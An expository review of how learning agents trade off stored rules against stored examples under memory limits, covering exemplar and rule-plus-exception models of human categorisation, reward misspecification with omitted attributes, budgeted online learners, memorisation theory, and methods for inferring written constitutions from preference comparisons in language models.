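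Later work has tried to improve the similarity measure and add a slower learner. *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) describes a 2017 version that learns its similarity measure while it plays. The paper argues that these methods can use only episodic predictions and can't switch to those of a second system that learns general patterns. *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) combines remembered sequences, habits and planning in one agent. ALEC, the 2025 method that steers a language model using a memory of scored texts, is another form of episodic control.

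These experiments support storing cases early on, but they don't show when an agent should start compressing them. That depends on how many judgements it still has to make. With 1,000 stored figures and 20 features, testing all 40 one-feature rules takes 40,000 checks, about as much work as judging two new figures by their nearest neighbours, so the search saves work if the agent has more than two figures left to judge. With 100 features, judging one case by its nearest neighbour takes 100,000 comparisons. An exhaustive search for the best 13 features would take as much work as 70 billion such judgements, even if each regression took no more work than a single comparison. The agent would do better to use a rule that a quick search can find, and to keep the examples in case it later finds a better rule.

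## Errors when memory is too small

An agent can keep its examples while it looks for a better rule only if it has enough memory for both. When it runs out of memory, it has to shorten the rule or discard some examples, and the two choices lead to different errors.

Suppose a shopper wants apples that are firm and unbruised, but shortens this rule to "firm". She wrongly accepts every firm but bruised apple, and so does anyone else who shortened the rule the same way. A shopper who instead remembers only four apples misjudges apples unlike those four. Her mistakes depend on which apples she saw first and which she has forgotten, so another shopper with the same tastes may misjudge different apples.

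### A budget of 600 bits

Suppose an agent meets 1,000 types of case equally often, and each type has its own combination of 20 binary features. The rule "purple is wanted" gives the right verdict on 950 types, and the other 50 are exceptions. Storing the rule takes 6 bits. Storing an example takes 21 bits, one for each feature and one for the verdict. An exception takes only 20, because its verdict is always the opposite of the rule's and doesn't need to be stored.

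| What the agent stores | Bits | Types misjudged | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rule | 6 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 28 examples, with guesses elsewhere | 588 | 486 | 48.6% |
| the rule and 29 exceptions | 586 | 21 | 2.1% |
| the rule and all 50 exceptions | 1,006 | 0 | 0% |
| all 1,000 examples | 21,000 | 0 | 0% |

With 600 bits, the agent has enough memory for any of the first three rows. Examples alone do badly because the agent would guess right half the time without them, so each stored example prevents only half an error on average, while each stored exception prevents a whole one.

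These bit counts are for an agent that has to describe each case by its features. If the agent already had a numbered list of the 1,000 types, it could name each exception in 10 bits and store the rule with all 50 exceptions in 506 bits, but the list itself would take 20,000 bits.

Agents with the same rule all misjudge the same 50 types, so consulting more of them doesn't help. But 36 agents that had each stored different examples could together judge all 1,000 types correctly.

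### Stakes, similarity and weak rules

The best choice of exceptions to store depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm, while one exception is 100 times rarer than the other types but does 10,000 units of harm when misjudged. Over about 1,000 judgements, an agent that uses only the rule causes 149 units of harm on average, 100 of them from the rare exception. Storing the 29 most common exceptions reduces the total only to 120. Storing the rare one and 28 others reduces it to 21, although the error rate is slightly higher. The agent should therefore rank exceptions by frequency times harm, which it can do only if somebody has told it about the harm.

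A similarity measure helps an agent that stores only examples. If the agent stores 28 random examples and copies the verdict of the most similar one, counting all features equally, its error falls from 48.6 to about 31 per cent. If it compares only colour and follows the majority, its error falls to about 5 per cent, but the similarity measure then contains the rule.

If no rule is right on more than half the types, a rule with 29 exceptions gets 47.1 per cent of them wrong, slightly fewer than with stored examples and guesses. The rule is then only a fixed default, and "always unwanted" would work equally well if half the types were wanted. Avoiding all errors would take 10,006 bits, nearly half the memory needed to store all 1,000 examples.

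### What optimisation adds

These error rates apply to an agent that only judges the cases it is given. An agent that acts on its reward function also affects which cases arise. If it scores an unwanted outcome highly and can bring it about, it may do so every time, however rare the outcome was before.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a reward function omits some of what a person values. In the paper's model, a state of the world has L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. The agent's reward function rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where C also rises with every attribute. The agent keeps changing the state to increase its reward.

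One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward function counts only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. The system starts with high diversity and well-being.

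| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the designers gain more revenue and quality than they lose in the other attributes. Later, each gain in revenue uses more resources, and utility ends below its starting level. With these numbers, utility ends at 14.1 whichever two attributes the reward function counts.

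Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the agent could increase its reward by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that its reward includes.

An omitted attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster. Suppose utility is $s_1 + s_2$, resources limit that same sum to 10, and the reward function counts only $s_1$. The agent then gives up one unit of $s_2$ for each unit of $s_1$, and utility stays at 10 however far it goes. For optimisation to make things arbitrarily bad, two conditions must hold:

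- For every level u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition fails in the example with a fixed rate of exchange, but it holds, for example, when utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms for each attribute, each unit of every attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

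Under these conditions, the result applies to every reward function that omits at least one attribute. An agent that stores 99 of 100 attributes gets no protection in the long run, though the theorem doesn't cover how long things go well first. In the 600-bit example, by contrast, every extra exception reduced the error. A memory limit can therefore do much more harm in an agent that optimises than in one that only judges.

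The theorem assumes that more of a counted attribute always earns more reward, so it doesn't cover a reward function with a ceiling, such as one that treats all revenues above 5 as equally good.

### Updating the reward or limiting the impact

A person could replace the reward function at regular intervals or switch the agent off. In the worst case, replacing the function doesn't help, because the agent might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one, so the safest choice is to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which gives up an omitted attribute only to gain an included one. If the reward function includes the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, any small increase in reward that such an agent achieves also increases utility.

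In the example, revenue and quality are the right attributes to count at the start, and the person has to intervene when all four attributes reach 5. The agent must therefore change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and must not prevent the person from changing the reward.

The other solution is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute at its current level. If the reward function is the person's own utility with those attributes fixed, any increase in reward is then an equal increase in utility. But if diversity and well-being both stay at 7, no resources are left to raise revenue and quality together, so the agent prevents the loss but achieves nothing.

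Combining the two replies works better. If the reward function first covers revenue and diversity while the other attributes stay fixed, both move to 5 and utility rises from 16 to 18. If it then covers quality and well-being, utility reaches 20, the maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly pairing the attributes with the most and least value per unit of resources leads to the best state if utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex.

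In this example, the agent needs to store only two attributes at a time, but the person has to remember all four. Updating the reward therefore moves part of the memory requirement from the agent to the person. Limiting the agent's impact uses the current state of the world as a record of acceptable levels, but the agent still has to detect changes in attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

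### Whether examples are safer to optimise

An agent that averages stored scores never scores a new case higher than its highest-scored example. It therefore gains nothing by pushing revenue far beyond the levels in its stored examples, and the theorem about omitted attributes doesn't apply to it directly. But its similarity measure can also omit attributes. If it compares states only by revenue and quality, a state with no diversity scores the same as one with high diversity and the same revenue and quality. The agent will then give up diversity whenever this helps it reach the revenue and quality of its stored examples.

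An agent can also be confident about cases that are far from all its examples. In the generalised context model, a wanted example at distance 0 and an unwanted one at distance 3 give a 95 per cent probability of "wanted". Distances of 10 and 13 give the same probability, because the model uses only each side's share of the total similarity. If the agent instead subtracts the unwanted similarity from the wanted similarity, the score is 0.95 in the first case and about 0.00004 in the second. An agent that maximises this difference has a reason to stay near wanted examples.

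Someone who chooses the cases can exploit gaps in a learner's memory. *The Forgetron* (Dekel, Shalev-Shwartz and Singer, 2005) gives a simple example, in which the learner can store B examples and there are B + 1 types of case, none of which resembles another. At least one type is always missing from memory, and the learner gives it a score of zero. Suppose the learner judges cases that score zero "unwanted", but every type is in fact wanted. An opponent presents a missing type, and the learner misjudges it and then stores it. Once memory is full, the learner must discard another type to make room, and the opponent presents that one next. The learner is wrong every time, although the rule "everything is wanted" would make no mistakes and takes almost no memory.

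Guessing at random doesn't remove these errors. Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile (2007), in *Tracking the best hyperplane with a simple budget Perceptron*, note that if a learner that can store B examples guesses "wanted" with a fixed probability on unfamiliar cases, some endless sequence of cases makes it err with a probability of at least 1/(2(B + 1)) each time. If B is 28, that minimum is about 1.7 per cent.

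An optimiser differs slightly from such an opponent because it searches for high scores, not for mistakes. If unfamiliar cases score low, it avoids them, and the agent's typical error is to miss good options. A strong optimiser can still seek high scores in cases that the similarity measure wrongly places near a good example. Examples are therefore safer only if the agent holds back in unfamiliar cases and its similarity measure remains accurate on the cases that optimisation produces.

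### Choosing which examples to keep

An agent that must discard examples can try to keep those that affect its verdicts. The classic method is Hart's 1968 condensed nearest neighbour rule. As *Prototype Selection for Nearest Neighbor Classification* describes it, the agent starts with one random example of each verdict. It then judges every other case by the nearest example it has kept, and keeps any case it gets wrong. It repeats this until it judges all the original cases correctly.

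The number of examples an agent has to keep depends on the order in which it sees them. Suppose apples have ratings from 1 to 10 and the agent wants those rated 6 or more. If it starts with the apples rated 1 and 10, the dividing line falls halfway between them, at 5.5, and it needs no others. If it starts with those rated 5 and 10, it misjudges the apple rated 6 and has to keep that one as well, for a total of three.

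Hart's rule doesn't always find the smallest set, and *Coresets for the Nearest-Neighbor Rule* (2020) reports that finding it is NP-hard. A set that judges all the original cases correctly may still misjudge new ones. The rule also keeps a wrongly labelled case among correctly labelled neighbours, because the case looks like an important exception.

Hart's rule needs all the original cases at once and sets no limit on how many it keeps. An agent that meets cases one at a time can use the Perceptron, which scores a new case x by

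$$f(x) = \sum_i y_i K(x_i, x).$$

Here $K$ is the similarity measure, and $y_i$ is 1 for a stored case that was wanted and −1 for one that was unwanted. The learner stores a case only after misjudging it, so its memory grows with every mistake. To limit this growth, the Forgetron takes three steps after each mistake once its memory is full:

1. It adds the new case with a weight of 1.
2. It multiplies the weights of all stored cases by a number between 0 and 1.
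3. It discards the oldest case.

The second step ensures that a case has little influence by the time the learner discards it. Too much shrinking would also weaken useful cases, so the Forgetron shrinks just enough to keep the total damage from discarding within a fixed share of its mistakes.

Dekel and colleagues compared the number of mistakes M with the performance of any fixed scoring function g, even one chosen with the whole sequence in view:

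$$M_{\text{Perceptron}} \le \|g\|^2 + 2\sum_t \ell_t, \qquad M_{\text{Forgetron}} \le 2\|g\|^2 + 4\sum_t \ell_t.$$

The loss $\ell_t$ is zero if g scores case t on the correct side by at least 1, and otherwise it is the shortfall. The norm $\|g\|$ is large if g has to separate similar cases sharply. The Forgetron's bound requires at least 83 slots and a norm of at most $\frac14\sqrt{(B+1)/\log(B+1)}$. These conditions exclude the function that beat the learner in the earlier example.

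With 1,000 slots, the Forgetron's guarantee covers only functions with a norm of at most about 3. If such a function has zero loss, the ordinary Perceptron makes at most nine mistakes, so it stores at most nine examples and never needs to discard any. The guarantee is therefore useful only when every such function has some loss. If the best one has a total loss of 500, the bounds are about 1,009 mistakes for the Perceptron and 2,018 for the Forgetron. A 600-bit memory, which holds 28 examples, is too small for the guarantee to apply.

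Cavallanti and colleagues proved a similar bound for a simpler method that discards a stored case at random. On average, each discard removes 1/B of the current scoring function, which has much the same effect as shrinking every weight slightly. Their bound allows a norm proportional to $\sqrt{B}$, the best possible growth.

They also tested how the choice of which examples to discard affects errors when the right verdicts change. The learners had to pick out news stories on a target topic from a series of 20,000, and the target changed up to seven times. Learners with limited memory tended to do worse than the unlimited Perceptron when the target never changed, but better when it changed often, because they had discarded examples of topics that no longer counted.

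Discarding the oldest example worked best when the budget was close to the number of examples needed for one topic. It did badly at around 1,500 slots in runs that repeated the four topics, because the learner discarded its earlier examples of a topic just as that topic returned. Random discarding gained less from a well-chosen budget but was less sensitive to a bad one. Discarding whichever example the others predicted best did much worse than the other methods on these noisy data. It probably kept mislabelled cases for the same reason as Hart's rule.

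An agent that stores examples of people's preferences can sensibly discard the oldest ones first if those preferences change permanently. If they change with the seasons, the agent can lose last winter's examples just before it needs them again. Random discarding is a reasonable choice when the agent doesn't know which kind of change to expect.

### Why rare cases need memorising

An agent might save memory by ignoring any case it has met only once. Vitaly Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this can greatly reduce accuracy when many types of case are rare.

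In his model, the data contain many types of case, some much more common than others, just as photographs of birds include common and rare species. Suppose the learner can't infer a type's label from the other types. After n examples, it has seen some types exactly once. A few of these may be so rare that they never appear again, while others make up about one case in n and will appear again. The learner can't tell from a single example which kind it has seen, so it has to memorise both.

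A special case of the theorem puts a price on ignoring these single examples:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{single examples misjudged}.$$

Here the error and the number of misjudged examples are both averages, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples of 50,000 types, where the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only ones of their type, and $\tau_1$ is at least about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the labels of these single examples gets nine tenths of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The lowest possible error is about 15 per cent.

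Here, a learner memorises an example's label if it gives the right answer on that example when trained with it but probably wouldn't if trained without it. This doesn't require storing the original example, since a large network can memorise the label in its weights. For an agent with little memory, the theorem means that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, whether the agent uses a reward function or stored examples, and that the loss falls mostly on rare types.

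Feldman extends the result to labels that may be wrong. A learner should still memorise the only example it has seen of a type if the example's label is more likely to be right than any other label, although the benefit shrinks as the difference in likelihood gets smaller. If it has seen many others of the same type, it can infer the right label from them and should ignore an example whose label disagrees.

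Methods that limit memorisation to protect privacy provide some supporting evidence. Feldman cites an experiment in which training image classifiers with such a method lowered their accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on house numbers. These methods also add noise to training, so the drops can't be attributed entirely to lost memorisation.

The theorem doesn't require an agent to memorise a rare case if a rule already predicts its verdict. In the 600-bit example, 950 of the 1,000 types follow the rule, so the agent needs to memorise only the other 50.

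### Rules with stored exceptions

Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, proposed that people learn categories in this way. Their model, RULEX, looks for a simple rule and remembers occasional exceptions to it. Palmeri and Nosofsky (1993), in *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, describe its steps:

1. The model picks a feature, with noticeable features more likely, and tests whether it separates the categories perfectly.
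2. If no feature does, it looks for one that works well enough, and then for rules that combine features.
3. Once it has settled on a rule, it stores exceptions. It always includes the features that the rule uses and includes each of the others by chance. It drops a stored exception that later causes an error.
4. To judge a case, it checks the exceptions first, then the rule, and guesses if neither applies.

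Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998) illustrate this in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces* with nine training items that have four features, each with a value of 1 or 2. Category A contains 1112, 1212, 1211, 1121 and 2111, and category B contains 1122, 2112, 2221 and 2222. The rule "1 on the first feature means A" fails only on 2111 and 1122. The model can correct these two errors with the patterns 2\*11 for A and 1\*22 for B, where the star matches either value. Listing all nine items with their categories takes 45 bits, while the rule and the two exceptions written out in full take 11.

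Palmeri and Nosofsky tested the model on 227 students, who learned these categories as drawings of rocket ships and then classified seven new ones. They analysed the better half of the learners. RULEX and ALCOVE, a network version of the generalised context model, both explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the average answers, so the averages don't show whether the learners used rules with exceptions or stored examples.

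Individual students' answers were more informative than the averages. There are 128 ways to sort seven items into two categories, and three of these patterns were especially common. Two followed a one-feature rule, and RULEX predicted that they would be common. The third was consistent with sorting by similarity to the training items, and only ALCOVE predicted that it would be common. RULEX explained 68 per cent of the variation in how often each pattern occurred, and ALCOVE explained 50.9 per cent, even though the researchers had fitted ALCOVE directly to these patterns and RULEX only to the averages. The most likely explanation is that different students used different methods. When questioned afterwards, some said they had used simple rules and others said they had memorised the items.

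Studies of memory also support the idea that people store exceptions separately from the rule. *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* reports that people tend to classify rule-following items more accurately but later recognise exceptions better, as they would if they stored exceptions in more detail. Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack (2021), in *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding*, found that people classified exceptions better when they saw them after rule-following items. This makes sense if a learner needs a rule before it can recognise an exception. In a 2026 brain-imaging study, *Complementary white matter networks support flexible concept learning*, higher values on a measure of certain nerve tracts correlated with better performance on exceptions, but not significantly with performance on other items.

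Some evidence counts against RULEX. In the dissertation *Evaluating categorization and connectionistic models of conceptual rule learning*, Choi told people which features mattered and had them learn the logical rule that connected them. ALCOVE fitted their learning curves better than RULEX did, even though the task was to find a rule. Nosofsky and Palmeri themselves don't consider RULEX sufficient alone and aim to combine it with exemplar-based generalisation.

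Their 1998 version partly does this. When features vary continuously, a new case almost never matches a stored exception exactly, so the model applies exceptions according to how similar they are to the new case. If an object 5 millimetres wide is an exception, one 5.1 millimetres wide probably is too.

An agent can use the same idea to save memory, but overly broad exceptions create new errors. If the agent with 600 bits stores only the first 13 features of each exception, it can store 45 exceptions instead of 29. Five exceptions remain unstored, and if the features vary at random, about five ordinary types match a stored exception by accident. The error falls from 2.1 to about 1 per cent. If the agent stores only the first three features, each stored exception matches about 125 types and causes far more errors than it corrects.

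The agent should store exceptions separately unless they share a simple pattern, in which case it should lengthen the rule. Suppose ten of the 50 exceptions are purple figures with a mark that no other purple figure has. Changing the rule to "purple and unmarked" takes about 5 bits for the second feature and its value, plus one to specify how the two combine. This corrects all ten, while storing them separately would take 200 bits. The agent still has room to store 29 of the other 40 exceptions, so its error falls from 2.1 to 1.1 per cent.

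Exceptions keep an optimising agent from choosing bad states only near the cases they cover. In the content example, an exception for the state with no diversity would still let the agent choose a state with almost no diversity. Applying the exception to similar states as well would exclude a wider region, but the agent would then move towards the edge of that region if its reward still rose in that direction. If the rule omits an attribute, adding that attribute takes less memory than storing an exception for every bad state it would rule out.

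## Written principles and stored cases in language models

Developers can give a language model its rules and exceptions as ordinary text, by placing a list of principles, a set of judged cases, or some of each before every request. The memory budget is then a length of text, usually measured in tokens. If a principle takes 25 tokens and a comparison of two answers takes 450, a budget of 4,000 tokens holds 160 principles or eight comparisons. Many current models can read far more than that, but a longer text makes every request cost more.

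Developers call such a list of principles a constitution. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model uses the list to give feedback on answers, and developers then train a model on that feedback.

### Finding a constitution that fits given choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this process. They start with comparisons that people have already judged and look for at most n principles that let a language model reproduce the choices:

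$$\max_c \; \text{agreement}(p_o, p_M(c)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n.$$

Here $p_o$ is the list of original choices, and $p_M(c)$ is the list of choices that a language model M makes when given the constitution c. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. Because n limits the number of principles but not their length, it restricts memory only if each principle is short.

Their algorithm has five steps:

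1. A language model reads one comparison at a time, with the verdict, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A second model turns the principles into vectors, and a clustering method groups similar ones.
3. The algorithm keeps one random principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant".
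5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

Findeis and colleagues point out that the result is a lossy compression. The fifth step causes part of the loss. If only one comparison in 50 involves a medical emergency, a principle about emergencies fails the 10 per cent test, even if mistakes in emergencies would do great harm.

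The test of the algorithm used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. Each constitution was built from 65 comparisons and tested on 65 others, and this was repeated six times. The language model GPT-4o predicted the original choices about as well with a constitution as without one. This was expected, because its developers had already trained it on similar preferences.

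The more demanding test reversed every choice, so that the constitution had to describe the opposite of what people wanted.

| Comparisons used to build the constitution | Agreement without a constitution | Agreement with one |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 27% | 66% |
| 324 | 34% | 61% |

A few sentences of text were therefore enough to override much of what the model had learned in training. But a judge that agrees with 27 per cent of the reversed choices agrees with about 73 per cent of the original ones, so reversing its verdicts would match about 73 per cent of the reversed choices, compared with 66 per cent for the constitution. In the larger run, reversal would match 66 per cent, compared with the constitution's 61. Reversal takes only one extra bit, and it would have worked better than the list of principles because it uses all the standards already in the model.

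The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed choices when given the same constitutions. With one of these constitutions, Claude models did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo but were somewhat less accurate than GPT-4o.

A constitution can also take more memory than the verdicts it replaces. The 65 verdicts take 65 bits, while "select the more polite output" has 29 characters and takes 232 bits as plain text. An agent that already has the 65 pairs of answers for another purpose would save memory by storing the verdicts instead of the constitution. The constitution is shorter only if the agent would otherwise have to store the answers too. Its main advantage is that it applies to new answers.

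### How much the interpreter decides

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), Clifford, Amir and colleagues, including Findeis, re-examined the method with newer models. They divided the work into three roles. The discoverer proposes principles, the annotator decides which answer each principle favours, and the executor combines the results into a final choice.

Suppose one principle favours short answers, another favours detailed ones and a third favours bullet points. Answer A is short, while answer B is detailed and has bullet points. The principles don't specify how to resolve this conflict, so the choice depends on the system applying them. A system that counts each principle as one vote picks B by two to one, while a system that gives priority to the first principle picks A. A language model that reads the whole list might pick either, depending on what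 it already treats as important.

Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters with six language models and three collections of comparisons: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Each constitution had 30 principles. The table gives the average percentage of held-out choices that each executor reproduced. Guessing would give 50%.

| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
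| language model that reads the list | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| most accurate principle that applies | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

The language-model judge and the majority vote used the same original list of principles but agreed on only 73.4 per cent of the choices. To refine the principles, Clifford and colleagues tested candidates on a small sample and dropped those that rarely applied or often led to wrong choices. They then showed a language model where the mediocre ones had succeeded and failed, and asked it to rewrite them. With the refined principles, agreement rose to 78.4 per cent. Each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

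The accuracy and agreement figures together determine how often each executor was right alone.

| Outcome, rounded | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| both right | 49% | 54% |
| only the language model right | 15% | 11% |
| only the majority vote right | 11% | 10% |
| both wrong | 24% | 24% |

Refinement mostly turned cases that only the language model got right into cases that both got right, and it did not fix the cases that both got wrong. Better wording therefore seems to have made the text specify some of what had been left to the judge, without capturing much more of what people wanted.

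Many of the rewritten principles contain exceptions. For example, one favours specific details about features, except when brevity is requested. These exceptions leave the executor fewer conflicts to settle.

The executor can also have trouble representing a good way of combining votes. Exact majority, like parity, is a short rule in some languages but a very long one as a decision tree. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves to compute the majority of d yes-or-no votes, which is 32,768 leaves for 31 principles. A tree that checks the principles in order of priority and stops at the first that applies needs only 2d + 1 leaves, or 63. A small tree therefore tends to behave like a priority list even when counting votes would fit the data better.

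The verdicts also depend on which model is the annotator. When two models both rated an original principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2 per cent of the time. A single model, asked again, gave the same verdict 80.5 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore ordinary inconsistency, but about eight percentage points come from the change of model. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73.0 per cent.

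Two constitutions can also fit the same choices about equally well and have little in common. On PRISM, a list from DeepSeek v3.1 reproduced 65.7 per cent of the held-out choices and a list from GPT-4o mini reproduced 66.0 per cent. The first included principles about relationships and understanding the user's concern, and the second included some about inviting further discussion and giving practical advice. This difference is a good reason to doubt that either list alone describes what people wanted.

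A comparison with Findeis and colleagues' earlier study suggests that a constitution may add little when the judge already shares people's preferences. With 30 original principles, the six models reproduced 60 to 68 per cent of held-out choices on AlpacaEval. In the earlier study, the judge without a constitution must have matched about 66 to 73 per cent of the unreversed choices. The test sets and models differ, so this doesn't show that principles reduce accuracy. But a judge applying a short list still makes much of the decision itself, so their combined accuracy doesn't measure how much the list contributes.

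### Reasons behind a choice

Some problems arise before anyone writes a principle. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) argue that a person's choice between two answers doesn't determine the reason for that choice. In their example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer politely asks the user to rephrase the concern in English. The other offers help, names the two words it can't interpret and asks for context. The evaluator preferred the second answer.

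A language model might infer from this choice that people like longer and more complete answers. The person who made the choice explained it by tone, writing that the first answer seemed a little snarky and that asking for English seemed dismissive. Both principles fit this choice, but they would lead to different choices between a long, rude answer and a short, friendly one.

If friendly answers are nearly always longer, more comparisons might not show whether the preference is for friendliness or length, just as with the figures that were always both purple and full. A written reason can show which it is from a single case, but the developers have to collect the reason and the learner has to treat it as reliable.

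Bell and colleagues therefore build principles from people's explanations as well as their choices. They also distinguish contextual principles, which come from people's experience of particular answers, from general principles, which come from what people expect of AI systems as a whole. Choices between ordinary answers are a poor source of general principles. If a model never gives instructions for violence, nobody can reject such an answer, and a constitution built from those choices won't mention violence.

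They found signs of this in two collections of text. People explaining particular choices mostly discussed whether an answer was direct and helpful, while people describing in advance how AI should behave raised safety, fairness and tone much more often. The two collections had different contributors, which may explain some of the difference.

Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one from the inverse method, both for their own use and for governing AI in general. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on standard benchmarks, although the one trained on the preferred constitution put more emphasis on ethics and safety in its answers. The survey is good evidence that people like the principles better, but weaker evidence that the principles describe people's choices better, since a list can appeal to readers without predicting what they would pick.

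### Turning 20 comparisons into instructions

A constitution can also guide what a model writes. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) used language models to turn 20 comparisons into instructions of 150 to 300 words, with a procedure adapted from Inverse Constitutional AI. They placed the instructions before each request to the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5. As a baseline, they trained a copy of the model on about 1,000 comparisons with DPO, the offline method described earlier.

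Another language model then judged the answers to 100 new requests in most of the subjects. The table gives the percentage of judged pairs that the first-named version won.

| Subject of the comparisons | Instructions against unchanged model | DPO against unchanged model | Instructions against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| technical questions | 66 | 71 | 83 |
| code with and without bugs | 71 | 67 | 82 |
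| avoiding false claims | 64 | 61 | 80 |
| mathematics | 78 | 79 | 75 |
| secure code | 73 | 68 | 73 |
| therapy responses | 84 | 81 | 71 |
| general helpfulness | 55 | 70 | 58 |
| average | 70 | 71 | 75 |

In the first two columns, the instructions and DPO beat the unchanged model about equally often. The instructions' wins over DPO in the last column are therefore not clear evidence that a short text works better than 50 times as much training data. The judge's preferences formed cycles on 13 to 25 per cent of the requests, so wins against one version are a poor guide to wins against another. The last column also uses whichever of three principle-writing models did best in each subject. Using any one of them throughout lowers the average to between 69 and 71 per cent. No people judged the answers, and for therapy the judge gave a usable verdict on only about 30 per cent of pairs.

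The results for general helpfulness are the most informative about compression. These comparisons cover many kinds of requests, and the instructions barely beat the unchanged model, while DPO beat it 70 per cent of the time. Using up to 50 comparisons didn't help. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that the preferences in this collection can't be captured in a paragraph. That is plausible, but when instructions and DPO were compared directly, neither clearly won, which doesn't fit their explanation neatly.

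Two texts with much the same content can lead a model to quite different answers. In an earlier test on five of the subjects, the researchers wrote the same kind of principles either as a prose description of how the model should behave or as a numbered list. When the comparisons were chosen at random, the description won 70 per cent of contests against DPO and the list won 47 per cent. The description did better with four of the five ways of choosing comparisons.

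Krishnan and colleagues also tested whether the principles help a judge to predict people's choices. The judge picked the answer that satisfied more of the principles. This raised its accuracy most on secure code, where it was least accurate without the principles, from 45 to 67 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly on two other subjects, but fell from 74 to 69 per cent on technical questions and from 77 to 73 per cent on false claims.

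The main experiment does not test a model that reads the raw comparisons. Instructions of 150 to 300 words take about as much space as one comparison between two 100-word answers, so a test at equal length would replace the instructions with a single judged comparison. It would be useful to know how badly the model does with only that.

### Building a collection of cases

A developer who prefers cases to principles has to find cases worth storing. In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to find them and tried parts of it on requests for legal advice. They began with 33 seed cases, many from a web forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and shows advertisements asks what the company's legal strategy should include.

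Next, they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts looked at five types of response, from refusing to answer to giving specific facts, and discussed what would make each appropriate. For the game company, the experts wanted to know where it operated, whether children used its games and whether the advertisers collected data too.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to vary one such detail at a time. In one version, the advertisers collect no data. In another, they collect data but keep it to themselves, and in a third, they share it with the company. If people judge two versions differently, the changed detail is probably the reason. Such cases resemble the earlier pair of figures that differed only in colour. GPT-4 may change other details by accident, so someone has to check the new cases.

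In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response is, and correct the generated cases. Feng and colleagues describe the rating task but report no ratings. They propose that a model then look up cases similar to a new request and adapt its response to the verdicts, but they don't implement this. The paper shows that experts can name details that matter and that a language model can write variations on them, but it doesn't test whether the collection improves a model's behaviour.

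### Rules and precedents in law

Lawyers have long used principles and cases together. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) compares two legal theories with two ways of guiding AI systems. He pairs Constitutional AI with Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should decide hard cases by the general principles that make the best sense of the law as a whole, and collections of cases with Cass Sunstein's emphasis on analogies with particular past decisions.

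Sunstein's approach has an advantage when people disagree about principles. Two judges might both accept that an earlier case was rightly decided, one because the decision was fair and the other because of its consequences. They can treat that decision as settled when they judge later cases, without resolving their disagreement. To write a constitution, they would have to agree on a sentence or choose one vague enough to cover both views.

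Caputo argues that neither written principles nor stored cases work alone. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but somebody has to decide whether it covers a bicycle, and adding more words to the rule only moves the problem to other cases. People learn what "vehicle" means here partly from examples. But after one court fines someone for driving a red car through the park, the next court still needs some principle to work out that the colour doesn't matter.

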